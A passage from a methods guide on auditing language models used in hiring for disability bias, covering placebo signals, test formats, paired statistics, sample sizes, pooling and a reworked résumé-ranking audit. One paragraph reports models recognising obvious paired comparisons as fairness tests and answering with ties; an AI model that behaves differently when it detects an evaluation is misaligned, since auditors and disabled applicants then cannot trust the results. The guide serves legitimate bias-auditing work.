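The reviewers should include people who have the disability in question and have applied for similar jobs. The auditor can ask them whether they would put this item on a résumé for this job, and how they would word it. Glazko and colleagues, a team led by disabled researchers, varied their wording by disability, writing "Deaf students" for one association and "students with Cerebral Palsy" for another. Four experts with experience of disability reviewed Phutane and colleagues' measures of ableist language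 independently before discussing them, and the same procedure would work for applications.

The rest of the résumé should be realistic too. When Castleman and colleagues repeated their tests with anonymised résumés from Reddit, the models picked the better candidate nine percentage points less often on average. A suite of tidy, computer-generated résumés may therefore make a model look more reliable than it would be with real ones.

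#### Length and style match

How an application is written can strongly affect the score a model gives it. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates, and had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and letters by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 points below, almost a full point apart. The differences were much smaller when the scoring models were also given the CV. Some models also favoured their own writing.

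The same writer should produce both the disability signal and the placebo, and the rest of the application should stay identical, character for character. This matters if one model writes the base application and another adds the signal, or if a person writes the placebo and a model writes the signal. The auditor can then compare the word count and reading difficulty of the two additions. For example, "I have been deaf since birth" and "I have lived here since birth" have the same number of words and the same structure.

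Matching applications should not remove features that are part of the disability. If an applicant with aphasia (difficulty using language after a brain injury) writes in short, simple sentences, an auditor who polishes them removes part of what the test is meant to examine. That writing style needs its own test, in which a copy of the application uses the same short sentences but doesn't mention aphasia.

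#### Models with known faults get the right result

The last check tests the whole suite. In mutation testing, which Castleman and colleagues mention as one inspiration for their work, software engineers plant a fault in a program to see whether their tests find it. An audit suite needs the same kind of test, so the auditor builds a few simple scoring programs whose behaviour is known and runs the suite on each.

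The table uses the same base score of 70, and every program adds six points for a leadership award before applying its own rule.

| What the program does | Base | General award | Tenants' campaign award | Disability award | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the subject of the award | 70 | 76 | 76 | 76 | Pass |
| Takes off five points for disability | 70 | 76 | 76 | 71 | Fail |
| Deletes every line about disability | 70 | 76 | 76 | 70 | Fail |
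| Takes off three points for all campaigning | 70 | 76 | 73 | 73 | Pass for disability, with the campaigning penalty reported |

Only the comparison with the placebo exposes the second program, because that program still scores the disability award above the base. The third program can't detect disability, but it fails because it can't detect the achievement either. A model designed to ignore disability and pass the test has to detect "leadership award" and ignore whose award it is.

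Someone who hasn't seen the suite's wording should write the biased program. If the same person writes both, the program may look for exactly the phrases in the suite, and the check will be too easy.

Varying the size of the penalty is also useful. If the suite catches a program that takes off five points but misses one that takes off two, a real model that passes could still penalise disabled applicants by two points.

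## Running the tests and calculating the difference

The auditor can give the model the same applications one at a time, in pairs or as a pool, and this choice can strongly affect the size of the gap.

### Scoring, choosing and ranking

| Format | What the model returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One application at a time | A score, or yes or no | Equal scores can hide a small preference |
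| Choice between two | The preferred application | A tiny preference can decide every choice |
| Ranking a pool | An order of candidates | An application's place in the list can affect its rank |

An auditor should start with the format the employer uses, because a gap that appears only in another format may never affect an applicant. Testing a second format is still a useful check.

Separate scoring can miss real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave equal scores to 59.8% of pairs of answers when it scored each answer separately. When it compared the two answers directly, it rated only 3.9% of pairs as ties and identified the better answer more reliably. But many of those answers differed in quality, while the two applications in a matched pair are equally good, so a model that has to choose between them can only follow a bias or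 choose arbitrarily.

A forced choice can also turn a slight preference into a large gap in selection rates. Suppose a model's scores average 70.2 for the base application and 70.0 for the version with the disability signal, and each score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 65, both versions are shortlisted every time. If the model must instead pick the version it scores higher, the base application wins about 61% of the time, and the impact ratio is 39 ÷ 61 = 0.64. With no random variation, the base application would win every time.

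Forced choices are more informative when the candidates also differ in qualifications, because the model then has a legitimate reason to choose. Wang and colleagues gave each model 70,800 such pairs in random order and fitted this equation:

log(odds of choosing i over j) = β × (difference in disability status) + effects of qualifications + effect of order.

For the models trained to follow instructions, β was −0.066. The odds of choosing a disabled candidate over an equally qualified non-disabled one are e^−0.066 ≈ 0.94, so the models choose the disabled candidate about 48.4% of the time. This penalty is about as large as the effect of six months less education.

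### Results that depend on the test protocol

Chen and Xiao found an example of this amplification in September 2026. When they made models choose between résumés, the impact ratio was 0.39 against an Anglo comparison group, which would normally indicate severe discrimination. The models also overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as ties, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. When the models scored résumés separately, the scores for minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

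Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues interpret forced choices differently in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026). They asked models questions involving gender, race and religion, some about a single group and others requiring a choice between two. Biases were generally larger in the forced choices, mainly when the prompt gave too little information to determine an answer. Adding a neutral option made the models choose a group less often, but their remaining choices were still skewed. The researchers therefore recommend forced choices as a stress test for hidden bias.

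These findings are compatible. A forced choice can reveal a preference that separate scores are too coarse to show, but it greatly exaggerates how much that preference would matter to an employer who scores applicants separately. If the auditor allows ties, it helps to report the share of ties and how the other decisions split.

The format may even change which group appears to benefit. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on requests for financial aid. When models rated requests one at a time, Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants scored slightly higher than white ones. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed slightly below white ones, and Hispanic claimants probably did too.

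Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the claimants. When the requests differed only in names that suggested race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the circumstances differed too, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The models may have detected that the obvious comparisons were tests, but an equal split is also the right answer when requests are otherwise identical.

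In September, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026). They sent 40,726 requests to five models and found no reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Being first in the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data can't establish that the true position effect is larger.

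When Vohra and Ravikiran later asked the models what the requests were for, the models described 89% of the obvious comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. The figure was only 2% when the candidates also differed in quality, and zero when the request contained one application. The models tied the candidates in every obvious comparison, including those where they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties therefore don't show that the models were hiding racial bias, but they reveal little about how the models treat more varied applicants.

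These studies concern race, gender and religion, so their results may not carry over to disability, though the problem with obvious comparisons probably does. An auditor should put the two versions of an application in separate sessions, or in separate pools of varied candidates.

With varied pools, every base application must appear equally often with and without the disability signal. Vohra and Ravikiran made this kind of mistake in one of their extra tests. The applications with Black names happened to be weaker, with an average rating of 2.96 under the original prompt, versus 3.39 for those with white names. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points, which shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications.

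### Varying the order, wording and runs

If a model always picks the first candidate and the disabled applicant always comes second, the audit will show a 100% preference for the non-disabled applicant. Running each pair in both orders exposes the error, because each applicant then wins once. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) counts a preference as real only if it is the same in both orders. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that most models favoured early options in a list of 160, so when applicants are compared in a pool, the auditor should rotate the disabled applicant through all the positions.

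The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, but Vohra and Ravikiran found that two rewordings had no detectable effect on the racial difference in hiring scores. The auditor should use the employer's prompt and add a few paraphrases to check whether the result depends on the wording. If the employer's prompt asks for reasons, the test prompt should too. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for a brief rationale reduced demographic gaps in some models and increased them in others.

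Many models also generate text partly at random. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times, in random order. The answers in each pair were similar in quality, as they are in an audit. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

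Setting the temperature (the control for this randomness) to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. An auditor should keep the employer's temperature setting and run some applications twice to find out how often the decision changes by chance.

### The flip rate and McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor has 200 base applications and makes two versions of each, one with a placebo award and one with a disability award. The model accepts or rejects each version in a separate session:

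| | Disability version accepted | Disability version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo version accepted | 90 | 16 |
| Placebo version rejected | 8 | 86 |

The decision differs in 16 + 8 = 24 pairs, so the flip rate is 12%. The disability version loses a place in 8% of pairs and gains one in 4%, a net loss of four percentage points. If 10% of decisions change when the auditor runs an identical application twice, most of the flips may be random.

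McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the decisions differ. If the disability signal has no effect, losses and gains should be about equally common. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (|16 − 8| − 1)² ÷ 24 ≈ 2.04.

This gives a p-value of about 0.15, which means a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time if the signal had no effect. Auditors usually require a p-value below 0.05, or a statistic above 3.84, so the result is inconclusive.

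The racial audit in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* shows why the flip rate alone is not enough. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants, one applicant at a time:

| Model | Only white applicant accepted | Only Black applicant accepted | Flip rate | Net gap | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.1 points in favour of white applicants | 185.6 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | 0.2 points in favour of Black applicants | 0.5 |

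GPT-oss-120b changed its decision twice as often, but the changes almost cancelled out. Reporting the flip rate alongside the net gap shows these changes.

### Score differences and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

If the model gives scores, the auditor can subtract the placebo version's score from the disability version's score and average the differences. This can reveal a penalty that is too small to change most decisions. For example:

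| Application | Placebo version | Disability version | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 71 | −5 | 5 |
| B | 68 | 66 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 81 | 74 | −7 | 7 |
| D | 72 | 71 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 65 | 61 | −4 | 4 |
| F | 79 | 73 | −6 | 6 |
| G | 70 | 73 | +3 | 3 |
| H | 74 | 64 | −10 | 8 |

The mean difference is −4 points. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test shows whether chance could easily explain such a pattern. The auditor ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the gains and losses separately. Here the only gain has rank 3, while the ranks of the losses add up to 33.

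If the signal had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Eight differences can have 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs, and only 10 of them are at least this uneven in either direction. The p-value is therefore 10 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.039.

Because the test uses ranks, one extreme score has limited influence. If application H had lost 60 points instead of 10, the mean difference would have been −10.25, but the p-value would have stayed the same. The standard version of the test leaves out pairs with equal scores, so the auditor should also report how many there were, because a penalty in eight pairs means something different if another 200 pairs had no difference.

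### Recalculating the GPT-4 results

Glazko and colleagues used the ten trials with identical CVs as a baseline. In three of them, GPT-4 made an error by failing to declare a tie. In the disability trials, an error meant ranking the enhanced CV second.

Fisher's exact test is suitable for such small numbers. GPT-4 made errors in all ten autism trials and in three of the ten baseline trials, for a total of 13 errors in 20 trials. There are 77,520 ways to distribute 13 errors among 20 trials, and in 120 of them all ten autism trials are errors. If errors were equally likely in both sets of trials, the probability of this result would be 120 ÷ 77,520 ≈ 0.0015.

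The next table gives the same calculation for every disability. Running six tests increases the risk of a false alarm. If none of the disabilities had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold of its position in the list ÷ 6 × 0.05. The last p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all those before it in the list.

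| Disability | Errors in 10 trials | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Deafness | 9 | 0.0099 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Depression | 8 | 0.035 | 0.025 | No |
| Cerebral palsy | 8 | 0.035 | 0.033 | No |
| Blindness | 5 | 0.32 | 0.042 | No |
| "Disability" | 5 | 0.32 | 0.05 | No |

Only the results for autism and deafness remain significant after the correction. Depression and cerebral palsy narrowly miss significance, and other reasonable choices change which results are significant. These are one-tailed tests, which check only for more errors in the disability trials. Two-tailed tests, which also check for fewer errors, double the p-values for autism and deafness, leaving only autism significant.

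The baseline matters too, because failing to declare a tie is a different error from ranking a better CV second. The later Seattle and athletics placebos failed to come first in 7 of 20 trials. Against that baseline, the p-value for depression and cerebral palsy falls to 0.025, and the results for all four disabilities remain significant after the correction. However, the placebo trials used an updated GPT-4.

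### Why ten runs are not ten applicants

All of these p-values treat the trials as independent, but every trial used the same CV and job. The p-value of 0.0015 is therefore evidence only that GPT-4 disfavoured this particular autism CV.

With a model that always gives the same answer, an auditor could make the p-value as small as they liked by pressing the button more often. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated answers like separate human participants inflates the effective sample size. A standard formula estimates the size of the problem:

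effective sample size = number of runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of runs per application and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same application. If an auditor runs 20 applications ten times each and ρ is 0.6, the 200 runs contain about as much information as 200 ÷ 6.4 ≈ 31 independent ones. Running 200 different applications once each would be much more informative.

Repeats still reduce random variation, but the auditor should average them for each application before testing the differences. Another option is a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups of related results at random and recalculates the gap each time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used four pairs for each job posting, so it resampled postings rather than individual pairs. If several test applications come from the same base application, the auditor should likewise resample them as a group.

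### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose adding the disability signal costs the applicant a place in 8% of pairs and gains one in 4%, as in the 200-pair example. The approximate number of pairs needed for McNemar's test is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 + 0.04) ÷ (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 590.

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. With only 200 pairs, the power is about 37%, so the audit would usually miss the gap. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more pairs, about 1,960 if the signal leads to a lost place in 6% of pairs and a gained place in 4%.

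Pairing lets an audit use far fewer applications. If about half of all applicants are shortlisted, an audit that compared two unrelated groups would need about 2,440 applications in each group to detect the same four-point gap.

The auditor needs 590 pairs for each disability that will get its own result, so testing eight disabilities takes 8 × 590 = 4,720 pairs. The same 590 base applications can be used for all eight. Each has one placebo version and eight disability versions, which makes 5,310 applications in total. Correcting for eight tests with the strict Bonferroni method, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, raises the requirement to about 960 pairs per disability. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction usually requires fewer.

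Auditors who find no significant gap should report the smallest gap they could reliably have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting artificial gaps in their triage rankings. When they planted a gap of 0.50 rank positions, their method measured 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

### Pooling results across disabilities

Some disabilities will have too few test cases for a precise result, particularly if the tests need recordings or live sessions. A hierarchical model can help by combining each disability's own result with the average across all disabilities. It assumes that the true gaps follow a bell curve around a common average, with standard deviation τ. The estimate for each disability is then

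w × its measured gap + (1 − w) × the average gap, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

and s is the standard error of the measured gap. The less precise the measurement, the more the estimate moves towards the average. Suppose the average gap is −4 points and τ is 2:

| Disability | Measured gap | Standard error | Weight on its own result | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −8 | 1 | 0.8 | −7.2 |
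| Stammering | −12 | 4 | 0.2 | −5.6 |

Pooling makes sense if the −12 for stammering is probably exaggerated by a small sample. It also reduces the risk of reporting whichever disability scored worst by chance. But pooling assumes that the auditor has no reason to expect one disability to differ from the rest. If an interview system handles most disabled applicants well but can't transcribe stammered speech, the −12 may be accurate, and pooling hides more than half of the harm.

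Pooling can also make an uncertain result look reassuring. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested whether a change to an evaluation method affected results in nine groups. When each group was analysed separately, six showed no meaningful effect and three were inconclusive. After pooling, all nine counted as showing no meaningful effect. In a disability audit, pooling could clear a model of bias against people with a poorly tested disability mainly because the model treated people with other disabilities well.

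Medical researchers face the same problem when they pool groups of patients. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes methods that pool less when the groups differ, or pool only groups with similar results. An auditor could pool stammering with other speech disorders instead of with wheelchair use. The auditor should report the separate results beside the pooled ones. A large but uncertain gap, such as the −12, is a good reason to test more applicants with that disability.

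## How a metric can hide the harm: a résumé-ranking audit reworked

An audit can calculate every statistic correctly and still miss a penalty if the test is set up so that the penalty can't change the numbers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit with this problem. The seven authors, six of whom work for the Indian arm of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, present their results as a worked example rather than a verdict on any product in use. The code and test résumés are available only on request, so outsiders can check only the published figures.

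### How the pipeline works

The audit has five main steps:

1. A language model writes base résumés with no name, age or other sign of identity. Some match the job and some deliberately don't.
2. The model receives each finished résumé and writes nine variants of it, with instructions to add identity signals and leave the skills and experience alone. Another model translates the results.
3. A language model extracts the role, skills, education and a few similar fields from each version.
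4. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, scores how closely the extracted text resembles the job description, from 0 to 1.
5. The software ranks the candidates, calculates nine metrics for each variant and labels each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail".

The third step could remove the disability signal being tested, because none of the extracted fields is an obvious place to mention a disability. An auditor should check whether the signal is still in the extracted text before concluding that it doesn't affect the embedding model's output.

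The example has five jobs with 100 candidates each, which gives 500 pairs for each variant. The shortlist is the top 10 for each job, or the top 15 for the metrics that depend on who is qualified.

| Metric | What it measures | Pass mark | Results for the nine variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference | Average change in score | 0.02 or less | +0.0013 to +0.0074 |
| Rank change | Average places moved in either direction, divided by 10 | 0.50 or less | 0.430 to 0.533 |
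| Flip rate | Share of all candidates who enter or leave the top 10 | 5% or less | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| Retention | Share of the original top 10 who stay in it | 0.80 or more | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Impact ratio | Retention divided by the base version's retention | 0.80 or more | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Recall | Share of qualified candidates in the top 15 | 0.80 or more | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| nDCG | How close to the top the qualified candidates are | 0.80 or more | 0.780 to 0.844 |
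| Equal opportunity | Change in recall from the base version | 0.10 or less | 0 to 0.04 |
| Equalised odds | The larger of that change and the same change for unqualified candidates | 0.10 or less | 0 to 0.04 |

The software also compared the base résumés with themselves, so there were 90 results in all: 86 passes, four marked "investigate" and no failures.

Three of those four flags were for nDCG, and they reveal little about bias. One was for the base résumés, which scored 0.786. Another was for a variant that scored 0.793, slightly better than the base. The fourth was for rank change in variant V06, which presents the candidate as an older woman with a disability. Its résumés moved by an average of 5.33 places, but the metric doesn't distinguish moves up from moves down, and V06 also had the largest average gain in score.

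### No variant changes disability alone

Yashwant and colleagues write that each variant changes one characteristic at a time. Their own list of variants shows that every one changes at least two. Six of the nine include a disability:

| Variant | What changes besides disability |
|---|---|
| V02 | Gender, distance from the job, languages |
| V03 | Age, languages |
| V04 | Gender, North African origin, distance, languages |
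| V06 | Gender, age |
| V07 | Distance, languages |
| V09 | Languages |

V06's rank change could therefore come from gender, age, disability or some combination of them.

If the effects simply added up, an auditor could still work out the effect of disability. V01 is an older woman without a disability who lives far away and speaks English as well as French. V06 and V07 together contain all of V01's changes, plus disability twice. The effect of disability would then be

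(V06 + V07 − V01) ÷ 2.

The average score rose by 0.0074 for V06 and 0.0025 for V07. The rise for V01 was between 0.0013 and 0.0074, so the effect of disability would be a tiny gain of 0.001 to 0.004. This estimate depends on an assumption that the audit can't check, and the assumption would be false if the ranker penalised only disabled people who live far away.

The variants also record disability only as yes or no. A "yes" can mean a stated disability, a health limitation or RQTH, France's official recognition of disabled workers, so the results can't show whether the ranker treats blindness differently from depression.

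### Each variant competes only against itself

The software ranks each résumé only against others of the same variant, such as V06 against V06, so disabled candidates never compete with non-disabled ones.

Suppose an employer shortlists the top two of five candidates, and the ranker takes 0.10 points off anyone who mentions a disability:

| Candidate | Original score | Score with disability signal | Rank among the disability versions | Rank against the other four originals |
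|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.71 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.64 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 0.69 | 0.59 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.66 | 0.56 | 5 | 5 |

Among the disability versions, everyone keeps their original rank. The flip rate is 0, and retention and the impact ratio are both 1. Yet either A or B would lose their place if they were the only disabled candidate in the pool.

In the full audit, too, a uniform loss of 0.10 would leave eight of the nine metrics at their values for the base résumés. Only the score difference would change, and it would clearly fail because it would be above the 0.05 limit.

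All nine averages rose slightly in the published score differences, so a large uniform penalty is unlikely here. However, a loss of 0.02 would also pass, and its effect depends on how close the candidates' scores are. If scores near the cutoff are 0.004 apart, a candidate who loses 0.02 drops about five places.

The audit's impact ratio also can't show which group loses, because it compares retention, which measures how many people change places. An impact ratio normally compares two groups' selection rates, but here every variant fills 10 places from 100 candidates, so every selection rate is 10% whatever the ranker does. Yashwant and colleagues nonetheless present theirs as a direct application of the four-fifths rule, the American guideline behind the 0.80 pass mark.

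#### The combined risk score

The software also combines all 90 results into one number:

risk score = (3 × failures + "investigate" results) ÷ (3 × all results).

A score below 15% counts as low risk. The published result is 4 ÷ 270 ≈ 1.5%.

If the 0.10 penalty applied to all six disability variants and nothing else changed, the software would report six failures and a risk score of (18 + 4) ÷ 270 ≈ 8.1%, which still counts as low. Even if V09 failed all nine metrics, the score would be only 11.5%. Seven of the 90 results also pass automatically because they compare the base résumés with themselves.

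Such a score mostly shows how many tests passed, so the auditor should report the worst result for each disability separately.

### A low flip rate can hide many lost places

V06 passed with a flip rate of 3.2%. With 500 pairs, that means 16 candidates crossed the top-10 boundary. Each candidate who left the top 10 was replaced by another, so eight left and eight entered. The five shortlists have 50 places in total, so eight of the 50 shortlisted candidates, or 16%, lost their place.

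The flip rate looks small because it divides by all 500 candidates, most of whom were never on the shortlist. It exceeds 10%, the level that counts as a failure, only if at least 26 of the 50 shortlisted candidates lose their place. The problem gets worse in a larger pool. With 1,000 candidates for each job, replacing all 50 shortlisted people would produce 100 crossings among 5,000 pairs, and the model would pass with a flip rate of 2%.

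Retention uses the right denominator. Of the 50, 42 stayed, which gives 0.84. The impact ratio divides this by the base version's retention, which is always 1, so it is also 0.84. All three passes reflect the same eight lost places. Recall, equal opportunity and equalised odds overlap similarly, because each extra qualified candidate in a top 15 replaces an unqualified one.

The fixed number of places also prevents McNemar's test from finding a difference, because the test compares losses with gains and the two are always equal.

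Even 16% doesn't prove bias, because some candidates might lose their place after any change to the text, or after no change. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) measured this instability by having four models score 572 CVs and recording how often people dropped out of the top five. Rerunning unchanged CVs changed 29.6% of the shortlist for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 18.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 2.9% for JEV, a model that returns decisions without writing text.

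The fourth model, Laya, gave identical results on every repeat run. But when the researchers added one line about gender, ethnicity or origin, between 12% and 24% of the candidates it had shortlisted dropped off the shortlist, whichever group the line named. Rerunning the same CV would never reveal this sensitivity, so an audit needs placebo signals as well as repeat runs.

Embedding models can be just as sensitive to small changes. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that swapping a name for another from the same demographic group disturbed rankings about as much as changing the apparent race or gender. With one model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of the top five résumés out of the top five. Yashwant and colleagues report one run and no placebo, so V06 could have dropped eight places because of the identity signals or because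 of small differences in how the language model wrote the résumés.

### The check on qualifications uses the ranker's own score

When the language model adds a disability to a résumé, it might also weaken the résumé, for example by leaving out a skill. Yashwant and colleagues propose checking for this by measuring how much the score changes between the base résumé and the variant. A large change would suggest that the model had altered the qualifications.

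But the score comes from the ranker under test. If it falls from 0.74 to 0.64, the language model may have deleted a skill, or the ranker may penalise disability. The check gives 0.10 in both cases. An auditor who discarded such pairs as badly written could throw away the best evidence of bias. A small change doesn't rule out bias either, because an added skill worth 0.05 would cancel a disability penalty of 0.05.

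In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for named applicants. Those with women's names had on average 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience than those with men's names. A model editing a finished résumé has less freedom than one writing from scratch, but it could still alter qualifications because of similar assumptions about disabled people.

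The safest solution is to insert only the signal and leave the rest of the text unchanged, as Ul Haq and colleagues did by adding single lines. If a model has to rewrite the text, someone should compare the result with the original. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) had a human reviewer check all 669 model-written profiles, which differed from the originals in grammatical gender. Errors were fairly rare but included altered technical terms and formatting.

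*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a statistical correction developed for models that score chatbot answers. A language model rewrites each text to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it, and the researcher compares the scores of the two rewrites. Suppose a base résumé scores 0.70. Adding a disability signal lowers the score by 0.05, but the rewrite also fixes some typos, which raises it by 0.03, so the new version scores 0.68. The apparent penalty is only 0.02. When the model removes the signal, the typos stay fixed and the score is 0.73. Comparing 0.73 with 0.68 gives the true penalty of 0.05.

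This works if the side effects are the same in both directions, but not if the model drops a skill whenever it adds a disability and restores the skill whenever it removes the disability. The method therefore can't replace a human check for stereotypes.

### What to keep from the original design

Including unqualified candidates strengthens the test. A ranker that raised the score of everyone with a particular signal could pass a test made up only of qualified people, but here it would also raise the scores of people who shouldn't be shortlisted. Unqualified candidates also show whether a system can do its job at all. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant experience. In the ManpowerGroup example, a fixed rule decided who counted as qualified, so a real audit would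 need recruiters to check those labels.

Yashwant and colleagues also require auditors to set the pass marks before seeing results. Three impact ratios had p-values below 0.02, but none remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

### A repaired version

The repaired audit keeps the five jobs and the 500 base résumés. It replaces the nine original variants with eight single-disability versions and one placebo, so the number of résumés stays the same. Each disability version adds one item, such as a role in a professional network for blind accountants. The placebo adds the same role in a network for rural accountants.

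The auditor then puts each version back into the original pool, one at a time, in place of that candidate's base résumé. Jouanneau and colleagues rank their profiles this way:

rank = 1 + the number of other candidates with a higher score.

The other 99 scores stay fixed. This requires little extra computing, because the embedding model scores each résumé separately.

Suppose the results for blindness are:

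| | Disability version in top 10 | Disability version outside top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Placebo version in top 10** | 35 | 13 |
| **Placebo version outside top 10** | 1 | 451 |

The placebo versions get 48 places and the disability versions get 36. The totals no longer have to be equal, because each candidate enters the pool separately. The impact ratio is 36 ÷ 48 = 0.75, which is below the 0.80 pass mark, and 13 of the 48 candidates (27%) lose their place. McNemar's test can now detect the imbalance (p ≈ 0.003), although with only five jobs the auditor should also check that most of the losses don't come from one job. The original flip rate would be 14 ÷ 500 = 2.8%, which would still pass.

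The auditor should also report the size and direction of the rank changes. For direction, Jouanneau and colleagues use the rank-biserial correlation:

(rank total of gains − rank total of losses) ÷ (rank total of gains + rank total of losses).

The correlation runs from −1, when every change is a loss, to +1, when every change is a gain. In the earlier example with eight applications, the gains had a rank total of 3 and the losses 33, so the correlation is (3 − 33) ÷ 36 ≈ −0.83.

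The average rank change and the correlation can each mislead on their own. In French, switching a profile's grammatical gender changed its rank by an average of 162 places with one embedding model, but the correlation was only −0.03, so neither gender had a consistent advantage. In English, another model had a correlation of 0.98, but the average change was less than half a place.

Testing one candidate at a time shows how a disabled person would fare in a pool of other applicants, but not what happens when many disabled people apply for the same job. To test that, the auditor can give a random half of the candidates the disability version and the rest the placebo, rank everyone together, then swap the halves and repeat.

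The auditor can also use the planted-fault check on metrics, by subtracting 0.10 from every disability version's score and seeing which metrics change. Plausible metrics can fail this kind of check badly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an early bias metric based on how much of a decision came from protected features. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.265 at identifying the decisions that those features had changed, partly because it did not account for how close each candidate was to the cutoff. A metric based on the size of the change in the candidate's score reached 0.963.

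## What audits of language models have found

Most audits of language models in hiring concern race or gender. The few that include disability mostly find that models favor applicants without disabilities, but the size of this preference depends heavily on the model and the task. Other studies examine what models write about disabled people rather than which applicants they choose.

### Alignment training and the disability penalty

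Wang and colleagues also investigated which stage of training causes the average penalty of 6% that they found. Developers first pre-train a language model on a lot of ordinary text. They then train it further on selected examples so that it follows instructions and behaves as people want, a stage that Wang and colleagues call alignment. The researchers tested 20 models that had gone through both stages and nine that had only been pre-trained.

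The researchers used public statistics on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates with realistic education, experience and skills. They made eight versions of each candidate, one for every combination of two genders, two races, and disability or no disability, and then drew 400 pairs of different candidates. Because the two people in a pair also differed in their qualifications, the researchers could compare the effect of a disability with that of an extra year of education, for example.

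Among the ten aligned models that had a pre-trained counterpart, alignment increased the disadvantage of disabled candidates by 152% and raised the advantages of female and Black candidates about fivefold. The table expresses these effects as how often a model would choose each candidate over a rival who differed only in that one attribute. A model with no preference would choose each candidate 50% of the time.

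| Candidate | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| Female | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black | 50.5% | 52.4% |

The percentage increases are large mainly because the starting effects were tiny. The pre-trained models chose almost at random, and qualifications explained almost none of their decisions. Alignment made the models respond more strongly to everything, including qualifications, and the weight on each type of qualification rose by 235% to 352%.

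The disability penalty shrank relative to the effect of education. Before alignment, a disability counted against a candidate as much as having 0.0345 ÷ 0.0214 ≈ 1.6 fewer years of education. After alignment, it counted as much as having 0.0871 ÷ 0.0967 ≈ 0.9 fewer years. Alignment therefore made disabled candidates lose more often without giving disability more weight relative to merit. The lost jobs matter more to an applicant than this ratio, and no employer would want a model that chooses at random.

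All ten are open models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, because the developers of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 don't release pre-trained versions. The comparison also treats everything after pre-training as a single step, so it can't show which part of alignment is responsible.

#### Differences between models, jobs and candidates

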